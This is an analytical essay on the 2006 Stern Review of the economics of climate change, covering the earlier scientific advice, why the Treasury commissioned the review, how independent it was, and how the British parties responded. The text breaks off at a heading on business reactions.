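# Why a Treasury-Commissioned Economist's Review Moved Climate Politics in Britain

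## The Stern Review and the scientific advice that came before it

The UK government published the Stern Review, a 700-page report on the economics of climate change, on 30 October 2006. Its author, Sir Nicholas Stern, was a former chief economist of the World Bank and at the time headed the Government Economic Service, the professional body of economists working across British government departments. Gordon Brown, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), had commissioned the review in July 2005. Many people credit it with changing how British politicians and business leaders treated global warming. LSE, the London university where Stern now chairs a climate research institute, describes it as one of the most influential reports on climate change ever produced. LSE employs Stern, but it also quotes the officials who ran a UN climate dialogue in 2007, who considered the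 review a turning point in understanding the economic case for action.

Stern's position mattered because it was in HM Treasury, the UK's combined finance and economics ministry. The Treasury designs taxes and controls spending, so every other department depends on it for money. The environment ministry (since 2001 the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, or Defra) has no comparable power over other departments. It can negotiate treaties, publish targets and issue guidance, but if a target needs a new tax or a large budget, the Treasury has to agree. An environment secretary who fails to persuade the Treasury has few other options.

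### What the review found

Two estimates were central to the Stern Review's message. According to the launch notice, which Resilience's *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) reproduces, unchecked warming would do damage equal to losing at least 5% of world GDP every year, and perhaps 20% or more. (GDP, gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year.) Avoiding the worst damage would cost about 1% of world GDP a year.

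The gap between 5% and 20% comes from what one chooses to count. Stern's team got the lower figure from a narrow range of effects and from climate science as it stood in 2001. They reached the higher one by adding newer evidence (such as that thawing permafrost might release greenhouse gases), harm to human life and the environment, and a heavier weight for losses that fall on poor people. They ran the calculations on a computer model called PAGE2002, which they chose because it handles risk and uncertainty statistically. The losses are described as "equivalent to" these percentages because the damage would arrive late and unevenly, not as a flat 5% loss each year from 2007. The team converted it into a steady annual loss so that readers could compare it with the annual cost of prevention. The conversion depends heavily on how much weight one gives to losses in the distant future, and according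 to the notice, models running over centuries do not give precise forecasts.

The 1% was the cost of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at 500 to 550 parts per million of "carbon dioxide equivalent", a unit that adds up all the greenhouse gases according to how much each one warms the planet. The level was 280 before industrialisation and had reached 430 by 2006.

Stern called climate change the greatest market failure the world has seen. A market failure is a case where ordinary buying and selling leaves people collectively worse off than some other arrangement would. Suppose a dyeworks stands upstream of a trout farm. Tipping used dye into the river saves the dyeworks £100 a week and kills £300 worth of trout. The owner of the dyeworks counts only the £100, so the dye goes into the river, and the two businesses together end up £200 a week poorer than they need to be. Economists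 call the dead trout an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Externalities are one kind of market failure.

The Stern Review estimated that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide would do at least $85 of damage if the world took no action to control emissions. Petrol and electricity prices included none of this damage, while many ways to avoid emitting a tonne cost less than $25. The review therefore recommended making emitters pay, through a tax, tradable permits or regulation. It also recommended public support for low-carbon technology and the removal of barriers to energy savings that already pay for themselves.

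### The advice ministers already had

Stern's team took all its climate science from other researchers, and British ministers had been receiving that science for years. Whether the review deserves its reputation therefore depends a good deal on how much those ministers had already changed their positions on climate change when Brown commissioned it.

The most consequential piece of advice came from the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that the Queen appointed and the government paid for. In June 2000, at the end of a study it had announced three years earlier, the commission called for Britain to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60% over the following fifty years. The target was bolder than anything in official policy, and it rested on a chain of reasoning that anyone could follow:

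1. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere should never exceed 550 parts per million, about double the pre-industrial level. (The commission was counting carbon dioxide alone. Stern's later 500 to 550 includes the other greenhouse gases, so it is the tighter limit of the two.)
2. The world should share out the emissions this allows by "contraction and convergence". The global total shrinks, and national allowances move over some decades towards an equal amount per person.
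3. If the allowances become equal in 2050, Britain's comes out 58% below its 1997 emissions. Call it 60%.

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's *Royal Commission calls for transformation in the UK's use of energy* (2000) sets out what this would involve in four scenarios for 2050. In three of them, the country would use much less energy in total than it did in 2000. Britain's emissions had fallen since 1990, but the commission called much of the progress "fortuitous", and government spending on energy research had dropped by more than 80% between 1987 and 1998. The commission also doubted that current plans would achieve the government's existing goal of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2010. One member, Richard Macrory, complained of poor coordination between departments, which were "not all singing from the same hymn sheet", according to edie's *Pollution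 commission recommends carbon tax to replace climate levy*.

A year later, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that periodically summarises climate research, published its third assessment. It projected warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100. Bill Hare, a climate policy specialist, wrote in *Global Warming* that the three assessments since 1990 had made the science certain enough to justify cutting emissions, and that scientists were growing anxious about how slowly policy was moving.

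The British government acted slowly on the commission's advice. Officials from several departments formed an Inter-departmental Analysts Group to work out what long-term emissions cuts would cost. In June 2001 Tony Blair, the prime minister, asked a Cabinet Office unit for a strategic review of energy policy, and a public consultation followed in 2002. In February 2003 the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) published *Our energy future*, a white paper, or formal statement of government policy. In it, ministers accepted the commission's recommendation by name and undertook to put the country on a path to a 60% cut by about 2050. They also made international agreement on similar cuts a key aim of foreign policy.

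The DTI had also estimated that a 60% cut would cost Britain between 0.5% and 2% of its GDP in 2050, by which time the economy would have tripled in size. It noted that the IPCC had a similar figure for developed countries generally, about 1% in 2050, for holding carbon dioxide at 550 parts per million. So the reassuring half of Stern's message, that preventing climate change would cost little, had been official British policy for more than three years before Stern published. The white paper's opening chapter has much less on the other half, the damage climate change would do. Ministers wrote there only that the benefits of avoiding floods and other damage should more than offset the cost. Defra did have guidance with illustrative damage values for each tonne of carbon, for officials to use when appraising projects. Stern added a single figure for the damage to the whole world economy, measured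 on the same scale as the cost of preventing it.

Scientists continued to press for action after the white paper. In January 2004 David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, called climate change the most severe problem facing the world, more serious even than terrorism, and criticised the Bush administration for failing to take it up. King had set up a panel of experts on flooding, whose worst case had nearly 3.5 million people in Britain at high risk by 2080. He also made an economic case for action, two years before 2006. He cited the IPCC's 1% figure, pointed out that the British economy had grown by 30% in the 1990s while greenhouse gas emissions fell by 12%, and put the damage from one flood breaking through the Thames Barrier at about £30 billion. But he did not have an economist's standing, and his argument did not appear under a finance ministry's name.

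Downing Street's reaction was mixed. Leapman (2004) reported in *We Face Climate Disaster* that the prime minister's office had sent King a memo warning him to limit contact with the media on a trip to America, and that the memo had leaked to a journalist in Seattle. I think the government was more likely worried about embarrassment in front of an ally than unwilling to hear its own scientist, since most of what King was arguing for was already government policy.

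Blair was meanwhile giving climate scientists a platform. In February 2005, about 200 of them met at the Met Office in Exeter for a conference on "Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change", funded by Defra. The conference grew out of a speech in which Blair had asked what level of greenhouse gases is too much, as Connoley recounted on the blog RealClimate. It was meant to give scientific backing to Britain's plan to make climate a central theme of its G8 and EU presidencies, according to Zemo's *Climate change risks worse than previously thought* (2005). The participants concluded that the risks were more serious than researchers had thought a few years earlier. IEMA's *Climate poses increased threat admits Blair* (2006) reports that Blair repeated this conclusion in the foreword to the proceedings, which were published as a book in February 2006.

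In June 2005, a month before the G8 leaders met at Gleneagles in Scotland, eleven national science academies, those of the G8 countries plus Brazil, China and India, signed a joint statement. They told the leaders that the science was now clear enough to justify prompt action. According to the Royal Society's *Global response to climate change* (2005), they also asked governments to identify immediate, cost-effective steps and warned that delay would probably cost more. Six weeks later Brown commissioned Stern's review.

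### A target without a tax

All this advice visibly affected what ministers wanted, or at least what they said they wanted, but it had much less effect on what they did. The clearest evidence is the UK Government's formal reply to the Royal Commission, *U.K. Government Response to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's Twenty-Second Report* (2003), which took ministers two years and eight months to produce.

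| What the Royal Commission asked for in 2000 | What ministers answered in 2003 |
|---|---|
| A path to a 60% cut in carbon dioxide by about 2050 | Agreed |
| A world agreement based on contraction and convergence | One possible model among several; too early to choose |
| The 20% cut by 2010 as a firm target | Still a "domestic goal", with a review of the programme in 2004 |
| A carbon tax on all sectors, households included | Declined; the existing levy on business energy stays |
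| Revenue from that tax for poorer households and energy efficiency | Declined; it would raise the overall tax burden |

Ministers accepted the commission's number but not the sharing rule that had produced it, and they rejected the tax that the commission thought would help to deliver it. Their reasons were defensible. A carbon tax would have raised heating bills, and in 2003 around three million households still had to spend more than a tenth of their income to keep warm. But these are a finance ministry's reasons, and the ministers' reply relies on Treasury documents for them, although the environment secretary presented it to Parliament.

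Since April 2001, British businesses and public bodies had paid a tax on energy, the climate change levy, with an 80% discount for energy-intensive industries that signed up to efficiency targets. The levy followed the recommendations of a 1998 report for the Treasury by Lord Marshall, the chairman of British Airways. It was the one significant climate tax of the period, and the government did not adopt the scientists' proposal to replace it with something stronger. This may suggest that a businessman's review for the Treasury carried more weight than scientific advice, though it is a single case and a levy on business is easier to win support for than a tax on everyone.

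From 2002 the Renewables Obligation required electricity suppliers to buy a rising share of renewable power. The government expected this, together with an exemption from the levy, to be worth about £1 billion a year to the renewables industry by 2010, with consumers paying most of it through their bills. Direct public spending was more modest. One renewables support programme, for example, was worth £250 million over four years. Departments bidding for money in the 2002 spending round had to submit a report on sustainable development that covered greenhouse gases. But no law obliged a future government to meet the 60% target, or even to explain itself if it fell behind.

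The trade press saw the problem immediately, and edie's *An impressive vision* complained that the goal was clear but the next steps were not. Opposition parties also found the plan short on specifics, according to CMS's *Energy White Paper*. When an MP asked that October what the government was doing to achieve the 60% cut, the environment minister Elliot Morley began his written answer by restating the goal for 2010 (Hansard, 2003).

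The emissions figures support the critics. Britain emitted roughly 550 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000 and about the same in 2005, less than 10% below the 1990 level, with five years left to reach 20%. Much of the earlier fall came from power companies switching from coal to gas, mostly because gas was cheap. On the policies in place in early 2003, the DTI expected emissions of some 135 million tonnes of carbon in 2020 (a tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide). The figures in the white paper imply that this is about 18% below 1990. Ministers had just promised a 60% cut by 2050, yet they expected that without new measures, emissions in 2020 would still be above their target for 2010. They hoped to cut another 15 to 25 million tonnes of carbon by 2020, which would have brought the reduction to between 27% and 33%. By January 2006 they were consulting again, in UK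 Government's *Our Energy Challenge* (2006), on their progress and what else they might do.

Before Brown commissioned the review, scientific advice had already given the government its long-term target and helped to give the prime minister a theme for the G8. The common claim that scientists had failed to move Britain's elites, and that it took an economist to do it, is therefore wrong as stated. It is more defensible if "move" means getting people to accept a cost. Ministers in 2003 could easily agree to a target for 2050, even with little belief in it, because they would be out of office when it fell due. Taxes and budgets are a harder test, and scientific advice had changed little in either.

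### What "moved climate politics" could mean

The claim that the Stern Review moved climate politics could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

**Attention** is how much politicians, newspapers and the public talk and worry about a subject. Researchers can measure it by counting articles and speeches and by polling people. King had already shown that a scientist could get headlines.

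**Agreement among elites** means that ministers, opposition leaders, senior officials, business leaders and newspaper editors accept the same basic proposition, for instance that cutting emissions now is cheaper than waiting. Attention does not guarantee agreement, since newspapers can cover a subject heavily because it is disputed.

Legislation is easier to observe. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which made a long-term target binding. It is harder to find out why Parliament passed it.

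Tax and spending are the Treasury's responsibility, so they are perhaps the fairest basis for judging a review it commissioned. If Stern's argument about prices had persuaded the people who set them, we would expect later budgets to reflect it.

Progress on one of these counts can happen without progress on the others. In 2003 Britain had a fair amount of agreement on a distant goal but no carbon tax. The climate change levy had taken effect two years earlier, with far less public excitement than greeted Stern. A review might therefore succeed completely on the first two counts and hardly at all on the fourth, and its admirers and critics could both be right.

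British climate politics changed greatly in the two years after the review came out in October 2006, but any of several other events could have produced some of that change. The Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding emissions limits for rich countries, had come into force in February 2005, a month after the EU's carbon market opened. David Cameron became leader of the Conservative opposition in December 2005 and made the environment a signature issue. The IPCC published its fourth assessment in 2007. These events probably reinforced one another.

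The review was itself a product of the trend it supposedly started. Governments do not ask their most senior economist to spend more than a year on a problem they consider minor. Blair had made climate a priority for the G8 before Brown commissioned Stern, so much of what followed might have happened without the review, which may have been more a sign of rising interest than a source of it. Comparing Britain before and after October 2006 cannot separate the two possibilities, because the sequence of events would be the same in either case.

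Some kinds of influence have better evidence, such as the Royal Commission's influence on the 60% target. The number is unusual, it came from a particular calculation, and ministers named the commission when they adopted it, so the connection doesn't rest on dates. Comparable evidence for the Stern Review would be a politician who changed position and gave the review's argument as the reason, a clause in a bill that officials can trace to the review, or a tax rate set by its estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon.

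## How the Treasury came to commission the review

Brown announced the Stern Review on 19 July 2005. On 6 July, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, had called for the Treasury to take a bigger part in climate policy. The G8 summit at Gleneagles ended on 8 July with little agreement on climate change, one of the two subjects Blair had chosen for it. Either event could have prompted Brown to commission the review. Other, less flattering explanations are that he was competing with Blair or that he wanted to occupy an official whose advice he disliked.

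### Two weeks in July

The Lords Economic Affairs Committee had opened an inquiry into the economics of climate change earlier that year. According to SourceWatch's *The United Kingdom House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs*, its members wanted to know how experts had assessed the problem, what part the IPCC played in that, and who would bear the damage and the cost of preventing it. Both scientists and economists gave evidence. The Royal Society's *Economic Affairs Committee* (2005) records that in April the society told the peers that people were using uncertainty about the economics as an argument for putting off emissions cuts. If that was right, someone had to work on the economics, because more climate science would not have helped much.

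The committee reported on 6 July, the day the summit opened. It recommended "a more extensive role" for the Treasury in examining the costs and benefits of climate policy and presenting them to the public. The rest of the report was awkward for Blair. The peers, advised by the environmental economist David Pearce, criticised the Kyoto Protocol, according to Prospect's *Political climate*. In *Stick to the target*, the climate policy specialist Michael Grubb complained that many readers took the peers to be siding with President Bush, who rejected Kyoto-style targets in favour of new technology.

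So the peers who wanted the Treasury involved probably expected it to be a sceptical influence. Two of them, the former Conservative Chancellor Nigel Lawson and the economic historian Robert Skidelsky, attacked the Stern Review when it came out.

At Gleneagles the leaders promised a large increase in aid to Africa, Blair's other priority for the summit. On climate change they agreed that they knew enough to start acting, and they opened a series of talks with the big developing economies, but they set no emissions targets. Environmentalists condemned the outcome because the leaders had not endorsed Kyoto firmly enough. Stern judged that "hardly any substance" on climate came out of the summit.

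Stern gave that verdict, and the fullest account of what happened next, in an interview with the BBC journalist Roger Harrabin, published as The Open University's *Professor Lord Nicholas Stern* (2015). After the summit, he and Brown decided that its results were limited partly because presidents and prime ministers knew little about the issues, especially the economics. Officials had done a lot of groundwork on Africa and much less on climate. Brown asked Stern for a review, and Blair backed it within "24/48 hours".

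Stern was recalling events from ten years earlier in which he had an obvious stake, but his account fits the dates. The summit ended on 8 July, which left eleven days for the idea, Blair's agreement and the announcement on 19 July. That is quick, but the government only had to settle the subject and the reviewer by then. It did not publish the terms of reference until October.

### What ministers asked for

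The Treasury was to run the review jointly with the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. Stern would report to both Blair and Brown by autumn 2006. Defra, which was responsible for most climate policy, was not one of the sponsors. Ministers gave Stern three things to assess, which he reproduced in the review's *Preface* (put online in 2014):

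- the economics of moving to a low-carbon global economy, including how fast to act and with which policies and institutions;
- the potential of different ways of adapting to a changed climate;
- lessons for Britain, "in the context of its existing climate change goals".

None of this required Stern to check the climate science or reconsider the 60% target. In the government's notice of October 2005, officials also placed the review within existing national and international policy. In the first item, they assumed that the world would move to a low-carbon economy but did not say how fast. The speed was still an open question, as many economists who accepted the science thought the cheapest course was to start slowly and tighten later. Stern could have agreed with them without exceeding his terms of reference or contradicting the 2050 target.

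Calling this the Treasury's review is a simplification. When Stern took it on, he gave up his post as the Treasury's second permanent secretary, a rank just below the department's top official, and his team worked from the Cabinet Office. He has encouraged the simplification himself, telling MPs in the Energy and Climate Change Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013) that he had been "sitting in the Treasury doing this". He remained head of the Government Economic Service throughout, and Brown announced the review, so people had good reason to think of it as a Treasury document.

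Stern had a team of 23 economists, according to the journalist Fraser Nelson, who interviewed him in January 2007. Consultants helped them, and the team commissioned papers from outside researchers. Stern was new to climate change. In a lecture in Oxford in January 2006, he admitted that until the previous summer he had "had an idea what the greenhouse effect was but wasn't really sure". His critics have quoted this, but his own fields, public finance and the economics of poor countries, were closer to what ministers had asked about than atmospheric physics was.

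The terms required him to consult widely. In October he invited academics, businesses, scientists and campaign groups in Britain and abroad to send evidence by 9 December. The Oxford lecture explained how the team was approaching the problem. In June 2006, four months before the review was published, he described the issues in *What is the Economics of Climate Change?* (2006). By his account, the team exchanged working papers with academics throughout.

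Independent experts did not formally peer review the report before it was published. Harrabin pressed Stern on this, saying some academics thought it had escaped proper scrutiny because the newspapers lost interest before anyone could digest its 700 pages. Stern answered that governments do not normally send their reviews to referees and that few had been as open as his. He added that in nine years he had found the odd typo but no "mistake of any kind".

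He was right about normal practice, but consultation is a weaker check than peer review. A review team can ignore the comments academics send it, whereas a journal editor can refuse to publish until the author has dealt with the referees' objections. Only the ministers who had commissioned Stern could have held back his review in that way. The lack of typos is also irrelevant, because the most disputed parts of the review were judgements, above all about how much weight to give distant losses, and a judgement can be questionable even if the arithmetic is correct. Referees would not have settled that dispute, but they might have made Stern show more prominently how far his headline figures depended on those judgements.

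### Why Brown wanted a review

Officials wrote in the October notice that the review followed from the decision to make climate change a priority of Britain's G8 and EU presidencies. Stern also linked the review to the G8 summit, first to Nelson (2007), in *'No one has the last word'*, and again eight years later to Harrabin. He told Nelson that climate had been "the other Gleneagles agenda" and that Brown thought they could approach it as they had approached Africa. The government's explanation is therefore supported by a document from the time and by a named participant who gave the same account twice, although governments put the most respectable motive in their notices and a participant may come to believe it.

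There is little to suggest that the Lords report caused Brown to commission the review, although the timing and content fit. The committee asked for the Treasury to do more on the costs and benefits of climate policy, and the Treasury began doing so within a fortnight. Some people connected the two early on. The economist David Henderson, who would organise the best-known attack on the Stern Review, discussed the Lords report, the government's response and the new review together in *Report, response and review* (2006). But officials did not mention the Lords in their notice, and nor did Stern in his account to Harrabin. Ministers also often take months to answer a select committee and seldom launch a major review to do it. The report may still have made Brown's decision easier, since anyone who objected to the Treasury moving into Defra's territory would also have had to argue with a cross-party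 committee of peers.

The evidence for rivalry with Blair is weaker still. Brown had wanted Blair's job for years and got it in June 2007, so he had a reason to take over one of the prime minister's favourite subjects. Brown started the review, Blair joined within two days, and they shared control of it. These events are as consistent with two colleagues responding to the disappointing summit they had just attended as with a prime minister hurrying to protect his territory. In a later retrospective, Stern (2015) wrote simply that both men had commissioned him.

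The Times explained the review as Brown's way of finding work for an unwanted official. This explanation needs more care because it is relevant to how much authority Stern had inside the Treasury.

Brown had recruited Stern from the World Bank in 2003 for a central job, running the budget and the public finances. In HM Treasury's press release, *New Second Permanent Secretary at the Treasury, Nicholas Stern* (2003), Brown called him "a first class economist with a global reputation", though such praise is usual when announcing an appointment. By 2004, according to LSE's *Nicholas Stern*, he was also working as policy director of the Commission for Africa, and in 2005 he left the budget job.

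In December 2006, the day after Brown had disappointed environmentalists with a pre-budget report containing only small green taxes, the Treasury announced that Stern was leaving. The Times then reported that Brown had disliked some of his advice, including "home truths" about long-term trends in the economy. It also said that Stern had never become part of the Chancellor's inner circle and had lacked a real role, spending most of his time on international reports. By 8 December, *Stern quits Treasury after Brown freezes him out* (2006), from the campaign group Oil Change International, was using the story against Brown. *Stern Lectures*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes climate regulation, used it against Stern. Resilience's *UK energy policy* (2006) carries a digest of the Sydney Morning Herald's version, which cites "friends of Sir Nicholas"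 among its sources. All three rely on the same Times article, which named none of its sources.

Stern denied it on the record, telling Nelson in January 2007 that he and Brown "got on right from the very start, and still do". But they were speaking in a Treasury office, where a Treasury official stood in the corner and edged closer to the table as the allotted twenty minutes ran out. A civil servant in that position could hardly have said anything else, so the denial is weak evidence. Nelson also noticed that Stern smiled at the mention of leaving.

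The dates of Stern's jobs fit both versions. Within about a year of being hired to run the budget, Stern was spending much of his time on Africa. This could be because Brown had tired of him or because a former chief economist of the World Bank was the obvious person to ask about African development. The anonymous sources were speaking seventeen months after the commission, in a week when any sign of a quarrel between the two men was news, though they may well have been right about the relationship. A falling-out would explain why Stern was available, but not why he was asked to review climate change. And if Brown merely wanted him out of the way, it was odd to give him a public platform and direct access to the prime minister.

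The Gleneagles explanation is therefore the best supported, and Stern's uncertain position in the Treasury plausibly explains why he had the time. If The Times's sources were right, Stern had limited influence in the Treasury, although some outsiders took his review for the ministry's considered view.

### Borrowed methods

British ministers had long commissioned independent reviews, in which a named person studies a question and reports in public. The minister writes the terms of reference, usually lends the reviewer a small staff of civil servants, and remains free to ignore the answer. Brown was especially fond of these reviews. Lord Marshall's 1998 report on energy taxes was an early example, and several others had recently finished or were under way when Stern started.

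| Reviewer | Position | Subject | Who asked | Main report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Wanless | Former chief executive of NatWest bank | Long-term cost of the National Health Service | Chancellor | April 2002 |
| Kate Barker | Economist on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee | Housing supply | Chancellor and deputy prime minister | March 2004 |
| Adair Turner | Former head of the CBI, the main employers' group | Pensions | Work and pensions department | November 2005 |
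| Rod Eddington | Chief executive of British Airways until 2005 | Transport and the economy | Chancellor and transport secretary | December 2006 |
| Nicholas Stern | Serving head of the Government Economic Service | Climate change | Chancellor, with the prime minister | October 2006 |

A review is most useful to a finance minister who has chosen the question and is already inclined to accept the likely answer. Wanless, a banker, concluded that the health service would need far more money for twenty years. Brown published the report with his April 2002 budget, in which he raised national insurance, a tax on earnings, to pay for more health spending. He could present the tax rise as a response to the case Wanless had made for it. Turner's Pensions Commission went less smoothly for Brown. Another department had set it up, and he disputed the cost of its proposals.

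The Commission for Africa was the closer model for Stern. Blair set it up in early 2004, with Brown and the musician Bob Geldof among its members, and Stern directed its research. The commission reported in March 2005, four months before the Gleneagles summit, so the leaders there had a detailed case for more aid. Brown and Stern concluded that the summit's discussion of climate change had gone badly because it lacked similar preparation.

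That may give preparation too much credit. The Live 8 concerts and a huge public campaign were also pushing the leaders on Africa. Aid cost them money but did not require them to change their own power stations or petrol prices, and Bush had ruled out Kyoto four years earlier for reasons that better briefing was unlikely to remove. The Commission for Africa had reported before the summit, whereas Stern would report fifteen months after it, so any diplomatic use of his review had to come in later negotiations.

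### How independent could an official be?

The Treasury's archived web page for the review links to an index of "Independent Reviews". Henderson's group objected to the word "independent". Carter, de Freitas and colleagues (2006), in *The Stern Review*, pointed out that the government had commissioned and paid for the work and that British officials had largely drafted it. The same is true to some degree of most British reviews, since civil servants also did much of the drafting for Wanless and Barker. But Stern was still on the government's payroll, as the second column of the table shows, while the other four could return to boardrooms, a bank or private life whatever ministers thought of their conclusions.

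Stern insisted to Harrabin that there was "absolutely no preconceived rubric or required answer". Carter and colleagues gave grounds for suspicion, but who paid for the report and who drafted it don't prove that anyone interfered with its findings. If anything, the anonymous briefings are evidence against interference, since an official who had tailored his conclusions to please Brown would presumably have been in better favour. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's writer, by contrast, thought Stern not loyal enough to the government, and called it unprofessional of him to have embarrassed his minister with such a one-sided report.

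The more serious limit was on which conclusions Stern could reach. Blair had spent his G8 presidency telling other leaders to act on climate change, and Britain already had its 60% target. As head of the Government Economic Service, Stern would probably not have announced in 2006 that the whole policy was not worth the cost, and ministers would probably not have launched that report as they launched the real one. His headline conclusion, that acting costs less than waiting, suited the government. He had more freedom on details that could embarrass it, such as how high a carbon price should be.

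Stern's position also gave him authority that outsiders lacked. As head of the government's economists, he was responsible for the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for deciding whether public projects are worth their cost. He told MPs in 2013 that the review's methods were entirely consistent with it. An official who wanted to dismiss the review's treatment of future costs and benefits would have had to explain why the Treasury's own rules, or at least his reading of them, did not apply to climate change. But Stern was responsible for both the rules and the review, so his assurance was not an independent check.

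The job plainly did restrict what Stern could say after publication. Turner could go on the radio and argue for his pension proposals against a reluctant Treasury. In January 2007, about two months before Stern left the Treasury, a committee of MPs asked him whether Brown's small green taxes had disappointed him. According to IEMA's *Stern refuses to be drawn on green taxes* (2007), he replied that it was not for him, as a civil servant, to "pronounce disappointment or enthusiasm".

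## How politicians, business leaders and economists responded

Stern's job kept him from commenting on what the government did with his review, but the Treasury had collected comments from others in advance. Its launch page, dated 30 October 2006, lists a file of remarks by leading economists next to the report. Robert Solow, James Mirrlees, Amartya Sen and Joseph Stiglitz, who had all won the Nobel prize in economics, praised the review there, as did Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University. The file also included remarks by Paul Wolfowitz, the president of the World Bank and until 2005 a senior official in the Bush administration; Claude Mandil, who ran the International Energy Agency; and Adair Turner and Rod Eddington, fellow reviewers for the same government.

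The file shows that some very eminent economists liked the review. It does not show what economists in general thought, because the Treasury chose whom to ask and printed only favourable comments. Spash (2007), an ecological economist who had his own objections to the review, noted that publicised backing from Nobel winners would lead people to expect rigorous work.

### A launch without questions

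Blair presided over the review's launch at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, with Brown and Stern beside him. According to The Independent's *Climate report demands action, says Blair*, the prime minister called the consequences of inaction "literally disastrous" and admitted that Britain needed to be bolder. Brown proposed that the European Union cut its emissions by 30% by 2020 and by at least 60% by 2050, and he hoped that European carbon trading would grow into a world market. Stern described his review as "essentially optimistic" because there was still time to act. The journalists Brown and Cornwell (2006) reported that Gordon Brown had also enlisted Al Gore, the former American vice-president, to help promote the review's message in the United States.

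IEMA's *Stern Rips up the Last Excuse for Doing Nothing* (2006) complains that the organisers "bizarrely" banned journalists from questioning the speakers, when several wanted to ask Blair what message he was sending to President Bush. It does not criticise the review itself. In its view, opponents of action had always been able to fall back on the economic argument, and now a former chief economist of the World Bank, who was clearly not a Greenpeace campaigner, had taken it away from them.

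MPs were not much better placed than the journalists. When the environment secretary, David Miliband, made a statement to the Commons that afternoon, the printed report had not arrived. Hansard (2006) records one member complaining that the BBC's correspondents had read all 38 pages of the summary while MPs had only a web address. Miliband blamed the printers. Peter Ainsworth, the Conservative environment spokesman, admitted that he had not read the 700 pages and had got the gist from leaks over the weekend. Most of what politicians and business leaders said that week was therefore a reaction to a summary, or simply to the fact that an economist had written a report on climate change for the Treasury.

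The government wanted a quick reaction. According to Jones in *Climate Change*, a Labour MP's guide to the subject, ministers timed publication for the greatest effect on the UN climate conference in November.

### What the parties said, and what they had said before

All three main parties welcomed the review, and hardly anyone had to change position to do so.

Blair called it the most important report on the future he had received as prime minister. But he had been giving speeches about climate change for years, and his government had adopted the 60% target in 2003. The government's more significant response was Miliband's announcement of a Climate Change Bill, which would write that target into law and set up an independent "carbon committee". This was a reversal. In *My green test*, published the day after the launch, the political columnist Steve Richards recalled that only a few weeks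 earlier senior government figures had been ruling out any such bill for the coming session of Parliament. The review may have tipped the decision, but Friends of the Earth and both opposition parties had already been demanding a bill, and Ainsworth told Miliband that he had "finally stopped playing hard to get".

The Conservatives had changed their minds about climate policy before Stern reported, under their new leader, David Cameron. He fought the local elections of May 2006 under the slogan "vote blue, go green" (BBC report reproduced by Cambridge2000, 2006), and made a well-publicised trip to Norway to look at the effects of global warming. On 27 October, three days before the review's launch, he called for binding year-on-year targets for emissions. Replying to Miliband's statement, Ainsworth said the Opposition strongly welcomed the findings, which revealed "little that was not already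 known" but put beyond doubt what his party had been arguing for some time. Miliband pointed out that the same party had opposed the climate change levy.

The Liberal Democrats had the longest record on green policy and were irritated that others were getting the attention. In April 2006 their leader, Menzies Campbell, challenged Cameron to accept five principles, which Bedford Liberal Democrats' *Campbell sets out environmental challenge* (2006) presents as a "minimum test of commitment". One was that green taxes, including fuel duty, should not fall in real terms. In *My rivals offer nothing more than hot air*, Campbell welcomed Cameron's conversion but remarked that Liberal Democrats had been working out green policies when "his nanny was still tying his shoelaces". On launch day Campbell called the review "a wake-up call", according to BBC News' *New climate change laws planned* (2006).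 His party's environment spokesman, Chris Huhne, thought the review had overturned the view that the costs and benefits justified delay, and he expected it to matter most to economists, to business and in the United States.

Politicians agreed in general terms, but not about taxes. Both opposition parties had promised green taxes before the review came out, as Travel Weekly's *Stern review adds fuel to green debate* (2006) reported on the day, but they meant different things by them. The shadow chancellor, George Osborne, told the BBC that he would use the revenue to cut taxes for families. Richards pointed out that this revenue would shrink if green taxes worked and people changed their behaviour. According to The Independent, the two parties tried to agree a joint climate platform, but the attempt collapsed over green taxes. In September 2007 Cameron was still reassuring voters that any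 new green taxes would be "replacement taxes, not new stealth taxes", in an LSE speech quoted by ConservativeHome (2007).

Brown's position was the hardest to read. At the launch he conceded that taxes had a "role to play", but he left the Commons statement to Miliband. Ainsworth used this against him, because Stern had said that morning that climate change was too important to leave to environment ministers. Someone had leaked a letter from Miliband proposing a range of green taxes, and newspapers that week quoted unnamed allies of the Chancellor calling the environment department's ideas "crazy politics". The Spectator's *Brown's green dilemma* (2006) collected these briefings and described them as typical of Brown, who it said would support a policy in public while being hostile to it in private. The magazine also found it striking that no mainstream party now disputed the case for higher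 green taxes. It suspected that the contest for Liberal Democrat voters in marginal seats had as much to do with this as economics did.

Richards had the most developed explanation at the time. He thought Brown knew he would have to do something unpopular and wanted "cover from a respectable economist", just as he had used Wanless to prepare the way for higher health spending. But Cameron's shift gave Brown better cover than Stern could. Richards compared the situation with the fuel protests of 2000, when lorry drivers blockaded depots over petrol tax. William Hague, then the Conservative leader, sided with them within days and briefly became popular, and the government quietly backed down. With Cameron competing to look greener than Labour, ministers had less reason to fear a repeat.

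This is one columnist's judgement, made within a day of the launch, but it fits the sequence of events better than the idea that Stern converted the party leaders. They had all taken up their positions before he published, so at most he gave them better arguments and an occasion to use them. Jordan and Lorenzoni (2007), in *Is there now a political climate for policy change?*, also discuss the reactions to Stern in the context of changes in party politics. Brown commissioned the review five months before Cameron became leader, so it can't have been a response to Cameron's leadership.

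Dissent in the Commons was mild and came from the back benches. Two MPs raised concerns without disputing Stern's calculations. One wondered whether ministers would use the review as an excuse to raise taxes on an over-taxed public. The other said that Britain could not solve the problem alone and that it made no sense to burden British firms with costs their competitors escaped.

### Business

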